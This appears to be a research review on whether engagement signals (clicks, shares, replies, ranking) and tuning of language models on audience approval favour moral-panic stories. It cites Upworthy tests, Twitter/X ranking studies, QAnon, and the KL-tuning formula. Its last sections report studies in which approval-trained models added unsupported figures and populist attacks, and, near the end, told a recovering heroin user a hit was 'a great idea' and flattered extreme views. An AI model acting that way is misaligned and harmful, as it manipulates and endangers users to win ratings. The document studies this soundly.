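In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Because these changes are relative, one more negative word would raise the average headline's click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 views. An editor would hardly notice this in a single test, but a site that ran thousands of tests and always kept the winner would probably end up with gloomier headlines.

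Robertson and colleagues then looked at separate emotions, using a dictionary that assigns words to each one. They had predicted that fear, anger and sadness would all raise clicks.

| Words in the headline | Prediction | Change in the odds of a click* |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More clicks | Up 0.7% |
| Anger | More clicks | No clear effect |
| Fear | More clicks | Down 0.7% |
| Joy | Fewer clicks | Down 0.9% |

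*For an increase of one standard deviation in the share of such words.

Fear words lowered clicks. The effect is small, but it is evidence against the idea that clicks push writers towards frightening stories. Moral words also lowered the odds of a click, by about 2.4% for the same size of increase, and negative words raised clicks less when moral words were also present. In a more exploratory analysis, combinations of emotions such as outrage and disapproval did raise clicks, so the evidence is mixed.

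The fear result has important limits. It comes from counting words in a dictionary, and a headline can frighten people without using any obviously fearful words. In the invented post about Marsh County, the line "The sheriff knows and has said nothing" is perhaps the most alarming, but a word count would mostly miss it. Upworthy's readers had also chosen a site known for good news. Most important, every test compared headlines for the same article, so the tests can show whether a darker headline helps a given story, but not whether readers would pick a story about a child-stealing ring over one about a dog.

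*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. A headline with a negative word had about 20% higher odds of winning against one without. The advantage was at least as large for headlines with "I" or "my", and for those with "she" or "his". Readers seem to like stories about a particular person. Predictions based on all the headline features together were right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

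Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned visitors at random, probably because of a server cache fault between June 2013 and January 2014. Both research teams repeated their analyses without those tests and got nearly identical results.

### What people share

People click in private, but what they share shows others something about them. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this may be why fear and anger seemed to matter more in earlier studies of sharing than in their study of clicks. Acerbi's result on threat gives that suggestion little support, but there is better evidence for moral anger.

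In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues examined about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional terms. Tweets had about 20% more retweets for each such word they contained. The researchers called this moral contagion.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that this kind of analysis could support the claim. They tried it on six collections of messages and got mixed results. They also used it to test a deliberately absurd theory, called XYZ contagion, by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each message. In a passage that MindBlog (2022) quotes, they report that these letters "predicted" wider sharing in four of the six collections. Presumably, the same method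 could link almost any feature of a message to wider sharing.

In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original analysis on 849,266 messages, using a preregistered plan, and found a 15% increase per word. When they pooled 27 studies by five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, the average was 12%. The association therefore looks real, though smaller than the first estimate. But this doesn't fully answer Burton and colleagues' objection to inferring causes from correlations. People who write "hate" may differ from other users in their followers, topics and timing, and a bigger sample doesn't remove those differences.

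Mentioning opponents may increase sharing even more than using moral words. In 2021, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden studied about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the opposing political side was associated with a 67% increase in sharing, according to the summary in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (Yuan and Chang, 2025). This is also a correlation, and a rival party is not usually a folk devil. But a panic story needs someone to blame, and this is the largest association with sharing in any of these studies.

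Good news can spread too. Gligorić and colleagues cite research by Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman on the most heavily shared *New York Times* articles, which tended to express either positive or highly arousing emotions. What spreads also depends on the platform. Yuan and Chang compared about two million TikTok videos with 1.1 million Instagram posts from the 2024 American election campaign. Moralised posts on abortion and immigration did well on TikTok even though users made fewer of them, while Instagram favoured posts about the economy. The platforms differ in both their users and their ranking systems, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

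Share counts can also increase the anger. Puryear, Vandello and Gray (2024), in *Moral Panics on Social Media Are Fueled by Signals of Virality*, analysed 237,230 tweets and replies about climate change, immigration and Covid-19. Tweets with more retweets drew a higher proportion of outraged replies, even after accounting for the wording, the topic and the author's following. In five experiments, they showed 1,499 people the same posts with different share counts. Higher counts made people more willing to express outrage, apparently because the threat seemed more dangerous.

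If angry posts get more shares and more shares produce angrier replies, a post could gather outrage without anyone adding a new fact. Puryear and colleagues call the result a moral panic, but they use the term loosely. Climate change and Covid-19 are real dangers, and the researchers did not check whether the outrage was out of proportion to the danger. They measured something closer to hostility and concern, two of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic.

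### What ranking systems promote

A typical ranking system predicts how likely a user is to like, share or reply to a post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that ratio, a post about a village fête with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.10. A post about a kidnapping ring with a 1% chance of each scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28, so it ranks higher in the feed even though the user is ten times as likely to like the post about the fête.

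Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what Twitter's ranking promoted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which set each came from.

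The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also expressed more anxiety and sadness, but those differences were only about half as large. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked set expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, according to the Knight Institute's version of the paper. Hostility towards political opponents appeared in 46% of the ranked political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

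They did not especially want those tweets, either. They rated the ranked set only slightly higher overall, and they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological set. This suggests the system was picking up reactions people had without endorsing them.

The comparison is good because both sets came from the same person on the same day. But a single day's feed can't show the slower effect on writers, who may learn what the ranking promotes and produce more of it. Milli and colleagues also asked about emotions and politics, not about secret networks or inflated victim counts. The closest measure they had to the fear in a panic story was anxiety, which the ranking promoted much less than anger.

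### Replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform, now called X, in September and October 2024. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to judge which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while posts promoted by the ranking system tended to run against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

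The values that the ranking promoted most included tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society. Panic stories often appeal to all three, but so does much ordinary news about crime and politics, and the study did not separate the two kinds of story.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched the user's values, but replies did not, and Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that didn't match. If the system treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts of the kind that caused the anger. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further and describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's results for likes and reposts contradict this.

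The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65 replies. The researchers say nobody has yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support to their explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports his response that the system's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to make people angry. According to Bier, in July 2026 X gave predicted replies fifteen times as much weight if the post came from a friend, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but he was in a position to know and was criticising the old system.

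### QAnon and #SaveTheChildren

The satanic-abuse story returned on ranked feeds several years before generative AI became widely available. In October 2017 an anonymous user called Q began posting on the message board 4chan. Q's followers came to believe that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a ring of satanic child abusers among leading Democrats and Hollywood stars. Their theory, QAnon, has nearly everything on the panic checklist: innocent children, a secret network, institutions that are part of it and a constant call to "research" and spread the word. It also made a rival political party into a folk devil, which Rathje's results suggest would help it spread.

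QAnon reached a much wider audience in the summer of 2020, when its supporters took over the hashtag #SaveTheChildren from a long-established charity. Many of the posts left out Q and Trump and warned parents about child trafficking. In July a rumour spread that the furniture company Wayfair was selling kidnapped children by listing them as overpriced cabinets. In August people marched in cities across the United States.

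A common claim in these posts was that 800,000 American children go missing every year. The figure comes from a successor to the Justice Department survey that had shown the 1980s numbers were inflated. The later survey estimated that families had reported 797,500 children missing in 1999, most of them runaways or children whose absence had a harmless explanation. About 115 were victims of "stereotypical" kidnappings.

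Facebook's recommendations helped some people find QAnon. NBC News reported in 2021 that a Facebook researcher had set up a test account in 2019 for an invented conservative mother from North Carolina. She showed an interest in politics, parenting and Christianity and followed Fox News and Trump. Within two days Facebook was recommending QAnon groups to her, though she had never looked for them. The test shows that Facebook could introduce an ordinary user to QAnon, but one invented account can't show how many real people joined because of the recommendations, or whether they would have found the groups anyway.

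People also found the hashtag through friends and lifestyle influencers, and the pandemic kept them at home and online. Police had arrested Jeffrey Epstein in 2019 and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell in July 2020, so a real case of abuse by powerful people was in the news. Research on YouTube gives similar reason for caution. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* cites an audit that found recommendations leading from milder right-wing channels to more extreme ones, but it also cites evidence that YouTube began steering viewers towards mainstream media around 2019. Milli and colleagues note that people often reach extreme channels through outside links and their own subscriptions.

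Ideally, we would compare ranked and chronological feeds in August 2020. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Facebook and Instagram, but only from late September. Users with chronological feeds saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political hostility did not change significantly over three months. Facebook was taking emergency measures against misinformation during part of that period, which may have made its ranked feed look better than usual.

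Ranking and recommendations seem to have helped QAnon grow. Nobody has shown that they caused the revival, or how much smaller it would have been without them. Such stories can also spread by other means, as the satanic panic of the 1980s did through seminars and photocopies.

### Different signals, different stories

Suppose four producers each tune the Marsh County post for a different signal. The one who wants clicks has little reason to fill the headline with fear. Judging by the Upworthy evidence, a headline like "I Asked The Sheriff About Her Missing Son. His Answer Was Awful" would probably get more clicks, because it has a narrator, a particular person and a negative word.

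Posts tend to get more shares when they blame somebody in moral terms, especially a group that the audience already dislikes. A sentence such as "These evil people are protecting each other" might be shared widely as a post even if it would get few clicks as a headline.

A false claim may draw more replies than an accurate one. If a retired deputy replies that 38 of the 41 children came home within a week, the system may count her correction as engagement and show the post to more people. Replies from people who argue with her may count too. Engagement from people who don't believe an inflated number could therefore help keep it in the story.

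The effect of rewarding watch time is harder to predict, because none of these studies tested whether panic stories increase it. TikTok's system reportedly used watch time in 2021, along with likes and comments, and Twitter's counted whether a user stayed on a tweet for two minutes. A story about a secret network might keep people watching, since a producer can reveal the network one clue at a time. But a video of a dog being slowly rescued from a railway line can also keep people watching to the end, and watch time alone doesn't show whether a viewer was frightened, charmed or trying to work out if the video was real.

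Most platforms combine these signals, so which version ranks highest depends partly on how the platform weights them. If Bier's account is right, X changed its weights in July 2026 and removed most of the ragebait without changing what users were allowed to post.

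## How could tuning for clicks bring out a story the model already knows?

Upworthy's tests and the studies of X dealt with posts that people had already written. A generative system writes new posts, so the effect of rewarding clicks depends partly on its base distribution, the mixture of stories it would produce without that reward. Tuning can easily make a story more common if the model already produces it once in a hundred attempts, but a story it produces once in a billion attempts may never appear during training, in which case it is never rewarded.

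### Retelling other people's stories

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 the stories from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each story and told it that it could leave things out. They fed each summary back in with the same prompt, for three steps in all, and ran every chain five times.

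The summaries kept the same kinds of content that people had kept. In a story about a girl's flight to Australia, they kept more of the bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. When a detail was ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag either to help her or to steal it, the summaries mostly made it bad. The gap was widest for threats. In a report on a new running shoe, statements about dangers, such as a strap that could cause sprained ankles, survived at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. The gap between bad and good events in the flight story was about 12 points.

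The running-shoe result is less alarming than it sounds, because the prompt presented the statements as help for a friend who wanted to buy the shoes, and any sensible summary would mention sprained ankles before smelly fabric. The old woman's bag is closer to a panic story, because the model added a culprit by making the man a thief, when the original left open whether he was one. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these tendencies to the training text, which people with the same biases wrote and passed on. Most of the change came in the first summary, so the bias doesn't need a long chain of summaries to appear.

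The bias is harder to see when readers judge the whole story. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) used 116 short stories that ranged from happy to sad. After three retellings, readers found the stories about as happy or sad as the originals, whether people or ChatGPT had retold them. More than half the concepts in each human retelling were new, while ChatGPT produced a short version and then mostly repeated it. The stable ratings are compatible with the bias, because a retelling could keep more of the bad details and still leave readers with the same overall impression.

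Longer chains tend to make text milder, at least in tone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, which had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Rude and disrespectful language quickly fell to almost nothing, and the two freer tasks made the texts more positive than rephrasing did. But a panic story doesn't have to be rude. The invented post about Marsh County contains no insults, so a filter for rudeness would probably miss it.

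In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each with a different emotion. They passed each version through 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, they prompted the model to pass the important parts to another AI agent. At the end, they used a different prompt to request a version for a human reader.

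| Emotion in the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety persisted through a hundred retellings, but a single rewrite then mostly removed it, usually replacing it with hope. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training models to be helpful has also made them write cheerfully to people. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models with and without that training. They also used only one post for each emotion, and a post about a new job is easier to make cheerful than one about a missing child.

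The same work included a test with a news article about renovating libraries. The retellings always kept the city's name, but most hedges and quotations were gone after a few steps. A panic story could grow in this way without anyone inventing a fact. If a report says that 41 children went missing and that most were probably runaways, a later version might keep the number and drop the explanation. Retelling doesn't always increase certainty, though. In a test with texts about artificial sweeteners, the cautious ones became more confident and the overconfident ones became less so. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that repeated paraphrasing made medical texts steadily more certain. Models don't always shorten what they pass on, either. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) found that AI agents in a chain of 15 tended to add to a message, although they were more accurate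 than people.

### Writing from scratch

Panic stories seem to be rare when nobody supplies a story to retell. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. In most of them, someone who lives in or returns to a small town finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and fixes this by organising a community event. Sometimes a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. He might count as a folk devil on the panic checklist, but the event usually ends the threat.

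The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a similar finding by Tian and colleagues, that AI-written stories were more positive and less exciting than human ones. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) give an example. They asked GPT-4o for a story about a parent whose drinking and neglect had led to a terrible loss, and it wrote one in which the father decides that he might honour his daughter's memory by changing. Readers in their study generally enjoyed the AI-written stories more than prize-winning human ones.

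Klinge and colleagues argue that training on human approval pushes models towards mass appeal, and that this produces sentimental stories. They didn't test the same model before and after such training, so this is still a conjecture. If they are right, one widely used form of audience feedback has been making stories more comforting, which would count against the idea that audience feedback always leads to fear.

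This mildness has exceptions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models revised people's essays, negative language increased by 24% to 38%, and positive language increased more. Some models also readily write hostile sentences about outsiders. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Among the 56 models that could work from those words alone, the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are", compared with 70% higher in ordinary web text. Models with further training to follow instructions and satisfy users were generally less hostile.

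Hu and colleagues then trained several older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The difference in the odds rose from 83% to 550%, and one model completed the sentence with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". When they repeated the training on one of the models without the sentences that praised "us" or attacked "them", its hostility returned to roughly its original level or lower. This shows that a fairly small amount of further training can make hostile stories much more common. It was not engagement tuning, though, because the models learned from the tweets regardless of how many people had clicked on them.

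### The tuning formula

Suppose a developer wants more clicks but doesn't want the model to forget how to write. A standard method is to look for the new model that maximises:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

Here the reward is the click rate. The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over everything the new model writes. If nothing has changed, the distance is zero. The number β (beta) sets how heavily the distance is penalized, so a small β lets the model change a lot for a few extra clicks.

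At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) has to be the same for every output. Rearranging gives:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the new probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. The formula is much older than language models, and physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains.

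Because the formula multiplies the old probability, a story that starts at zero stays at zero, so tuning can only select among stories the model can already tell. However, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, even if it is too small to notice. Training can make some of these texts noticeably more common, but only after sampling them. If a story has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each output and the developer samples 100,000 outputs, there is only about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once.

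### Panic stories against dogs

Suppose that 1% of a model's posts are panic stories, with a click rate of 6% each, and that all its other posts have a click rate of 5%. With β = 0.005, the extra percentage point multiplies the odds of a panic story by exp(0.01 ÷ 0.005), or about 7.4, and the panic share rises from 1% to about 7%. Halving β squares the multiplier, to about 55, and the share rises to about 36%. The average click rate is then 5.36%, up from 5.01% before tuning, so a small gain in clicks can come with a large change in what the model writes.

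Now let another 1% of the posts be animal videos with a click rate of 7%.

| Share of output | Before tuning | β = 0.005 | β = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic stories, no animal videos | 1% | 7% | 36% |
| Panic stories, with animal videos | 1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Animal videos | 1% | 34% | 95% |
| Everything else, with animal videos | 98% | 61% | 3% |

Panic stories are as attractive as before, but under strong tuning animal videos displace them. As β gets smaller, a category's share grows only while its click rate is above the current average. The average starts at about 5%, so panic stories gain share at first, then lose it once animal videos push the average past 6%. Their share never reaches 5%, and at β = 0.002 it is about 0.7%, lower than before tuning. Panic stories dominate under strong tuning only if no other category has a higher click rate.

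These click rates are invented, and a gap of one percentage point is larger than is realistic. At Upworthy, one more negative word added only about 0.03 percentage points to the average headline's click rate. With a gap that small, even β = 0.0025 would raise the panic share from 1% to about 1.1%. A noticeable change would require a much smaller β or a signal with larger differences.

However, an average click rate can hide a few very successful stories. In the case without animal videos, if half the panic stories have a click rate of 8% and the other half 4%, the average is still 6%. But with β = 0.005, the panic share rises to about 67% instead of 7%, and almost all of it comes from the successful half. Someone who compared only the average click rates of panic stories and other posts would miss this. Dog rescues could have the same advantage if a few did extremely well.

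Real training can also produce less variety than the formula predicts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the distance penalty only opposes this push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, on tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid, a small β tends to leave a model repeating a few outputs if it can't reproduce the ideal mixture. A model tuned very hard on clicks might therefore produce the same dog video or the same kidnapping story over and over.

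### Prompts, audiences and novelty

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A request for local news might produce panic stories 1% of the time, while a request to warn parents about kidnappers might produce them 40% of the time. With the click rates from the first example and β = 0.005, tuning raises the second prompt's share to 83%. In this example, the producer's choice of prompt raises the odds of a panic story far more than the tuning does.

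Even if animal stories get more clicks on average, panic stories can become common when a developer tunes separate models for different audiences. Suppose one viewer in five clicks on panic stories 10% of the time and on everything else, including animals, 5% of the time. The others click on animals 7.5% of the time and on everything else 5%. The averages across all viewers are then the same as in the table, at 6% for panic stories, 7% for animals and 5% for the rest. With β = 0.005, a single model tuned for everybody produces panic stories 4.6% of the time. If the developer instead tunes a separate model for each group, the first group gets almost nothing but panic stories and the second gets hardly any, which makes the panic share about 20% across all viewers. A single model that takes the user's history into account could have much the same effect.

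People also get bored. If animal videos fill 95% of a feed, their click rate may well drop. Suppose it falls to 5.5% while the rate for panic stories, which viewers have hardly seen lately, stays at 6%. If the developer tunes the original model again with β = 0.0025, panic stories make up about 34% of the output and animal videos less than 5%. Viewers may then tire of panic stories too. A producer can vary a panic story by changing the county and the culprit, but animal stories are just as easy to vary, and none of the retelling experiments measured which kind stays interesting longer.

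Safety training can make panic stories rarer, but it may only delay them. Suppose it cuts their share from 1% to 0.01% before any tuning on clicks. In the example without animals, β = 0.0025 then gives a panic share of about 0.5% instead of 36%. But the share will reach 36% again if the developer tunes harder for clicks and lowers β to about 0.00116. Subtracting two percentage points from the reward for every panic story would have a more lasting effect. Panic stories would then have a lower reward than ordinary posts, so harder tuning would make them rarer.

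### Telling convergence from recall

In the examples so far, a panic story is a single thing that the model either tells or doesn't, which is close to recall. Convergence, where the content is new, could happen if clicks reward each trope separately.

If each of the six panic tropes appears in 10% of a model's stories, independently of the others, all six appear together in one story in a million. If each trope also adds one percentage point to the click rate, tuning with β = 0.005 raises each trope's frequency to about 45%, and 0.8% of stories have all six. With β = 0.0025, each trope appears in about 86% of stories, and 40% have all six. Complete panic stories don't have to be common at the start, because training would sample many stories with one or two tropes, and rewarding those would gradually bring the rest together. The result could look a lot like invention, although under the formula,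 tuning only selects among stories the model could already write.

The assumptions here favour convergence. The tropes' effects on clicks might not add up, since adding a call to act to a story that already has a villain may not bring more clicks. Some tropes could reduce clicks, as fear words did at Upworthy. If only the folk devil attracted clicks, tuning would mostly produce more villains and leave the other five tropes about as common as before.

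If tuning brings out stories the model already knows, the tuned model should repeat particular ones with their original details, such as tunnels under a preschool or 50,000 sacrifices a year. Those stories should also appear in a large enough sample from the untuned model.

Another check is to compare tuned models that began with different base distributions, but this can mislead if researchers stop tuning too early. With the click rates from the first example and β = 0.0025, a model that starts at 1% ends at 36%, and one that starts at 0.01% ends at 0.5%, even though the same reward raised both. A single comparison after mild tuning would mostly reflect where each model began, so to test for convergence, researchers would have to tune harder and see whether the gap closes.

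Even if all six tropes become more common, the audience may not have rewarded all six. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small artificial model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A second trait tended to occur alongside quality but did not affect the reward. It became more common anyway, and it became rarer when the researchers reversed the correlation. Inflated victim counts could spread in the same way if the model's stories about secret networks usually include them. To check whether the audience rewards the count itself, researchers could take one story, remove only the number, and test both versions on the same audience.

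## What happens when a model is trained on audience approval?

The click rates in the examples of the tuning formula were made up. Researchers and companies have trained models on real or simulated approval, and their results give a better idea of how this training changes a model. None of them looked for panic stories, but several measured related features, such as invented numbers or attacks on opponents.

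### Moloch's Bargain

The closest experiment is El and Zou's (2025) *Moloch's Bargain*, their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing good behaviour. They trained two small language models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. For the news posts, they prompted the models to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

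OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Qwen or Llama wrote two posts about the same article, and each character chose which one to like. The characters saw only the posts, so they couldn't check a number against the article.

El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept whichever of two posts most characters liked and trained the model to imitate it, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict each character's comments on both posts. Afterwards, they used GPT-4o to check the new posts, speeches and pitches for problems.

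| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported number in a news post | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsupported number in a speech | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in a speech | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
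| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a news post | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Misrepresentation in a sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in social media posts, which occurred when Qwen was trained with text feedback. Qwen's count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. Populist language in speeches was much more common to begin with, so about 34 extra speeches raised Qwen's rate by only 12.5%.

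El and Zou's abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote-share gain comes from Llama, but the other two figures come from Qwen, which gained 2.4 percentage points in vote share with that training method.

"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that does not appear in the source. This would include a true figure from elsewhere, but not an invented kidnapper.

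Unsupported numbers explain at most a third of Qwen's gain in popularity with the characters. After text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's posts, 7.5 points better than chance. Fewer than 5% of its posts contained an unsupported number, so even if those posts had won every contest, they would have added only about 2.4 points. Llama's posts also became more popular while unsupported numbers became rarer in them, so the characters weren't simply choosing posts with such numbers.

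Picking the better of two posts also limits how much the audience could have changed Qwen's output. If 1.66% of posts contain an unsupported number, about 3.3% of pairs include at least one such post, so even if those posts always won, they would make up at most about 3.3% of the winners. Qwen ended above that limit, at 4.0% with one method and 4.8% with the other. The first measurement may have been low by chance, or imitating the winners may have changed Qwen's style in a way that brought in more numbers. A copy of Qwen trained on randomly chosen posts would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

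### Two examples on the panic checklist

One news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model gave no figure, but after training with text feedback, it wrote that the bomb had killed 80. In another example, an untrained model wrote a speech that described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training with either method, the model wrote a speech that instead attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

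| Trope | Bombing post after text feedback | Speech after training |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent victim | Yes, the people killed | No |
| Folk devil | No | Yes, the "radical progressive left" |
| Hidden network | No | No |
| Inflated number | Yes, 80 deaths instead of 78 | No |
| Failing institution | No | No |
| Call to act | No | No |
| Score | 2 | 1 |

The untrained versions scored one and zero, so training added one point to each. The invented post about Marsh County scored six. These scores are for short excerpts, and the complete texts might score a little higher.

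The death toll rose by less than 3%, and since the article said "at least", 80 may have been correct. The campaigners' figures in the 1980s were much further from the truth. For the speech, both training methods produced the same phrase about the radical left, which suggests that it came from the candidate's own biography. If so, training made the model more likely to repeat the candidate's most hostile line, and the model did not have to invent an enemy.

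The check for populist language comes closest to measuring a moral-panic trope. One of its sample phrases, "the system is broken", implies a failing institution. But the check also counted "fight for the people", and a speech can contain either phrase without mentioning an innocent victim or a hidden network. El and Zou did not check for endangered children, secret networks or folk devils.

### A second simulated audience

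In an appendix, El and Zou repeat the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city or the countryside. Populist language rose again in both models with both training methods. Llama's rate, for example, rose from 20.9% to 23.9% with rejection fine-tuning and 24.4% with text feedback.

Most of the other increases were less consistent. Unsupported numbers in news posts became more common in only one of four comparisons, when Qwen's rate rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback, and rarer in the other three. Across all the checks, 18 of 20 comparisons worsened with the film characters, but only 13 of 20 with the second audience. El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust, while the others depend on how they describe the audience.

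The second round also shows roughly how much the rates vary by chance. The untrained models had never encountered either audience, so their rates should have been similar in both rounds. But Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers in news posts went from 1.66% in the first round to 2.70% in the second, and Llama's went from 7.78% to 5.86%. Llama's rate of populist language differed by about two points between rounds, as much as training had added in the first. The paper's error margins don't include this variation, because they come from running GPT-4o's check three times. The rise in populist language is probably real, since it appeared in all eight comparisons, but its size is uncertain.

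### Would real readers choose the same posts?

El and Zou tested only the sales task on people, not the news posts or speeches. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama after text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. The experiment also doesn't show whether people preferred the misleading descriptions in particular.

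Simulated approval may be a poor guide to how real audiences rate posts and answers online. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer site Quora, its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and Reddit. The four AI models they tested identified which of four answers to a question had received the most votes only 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

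Real people tended to vote for emotional and strikingly worded answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to write more engaging answers, the models mostly added explicit reasoning. A simulated audience might therefore reward calmer posts than a real one would, in which case Moloch's Bargain would understate the drift towards emotional stories. However, when 100 people compared ordinary AI answers with real ones, they preferred the AI answers about 60% of the time. People choosing between two texts may behave differently from people voting on whatever a site shows them.

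### Users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained their models for much longer. They collected conversations with simulated users, trained the model on those the users rated best and worst, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting.

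In one setting, users described a harmful urge and gave a good rating if the chatbot encouraged it. After training, the chatbot told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was "a great idea". In another, users asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with them, however extreme their views, and praised Stalin in one reply about political violence.

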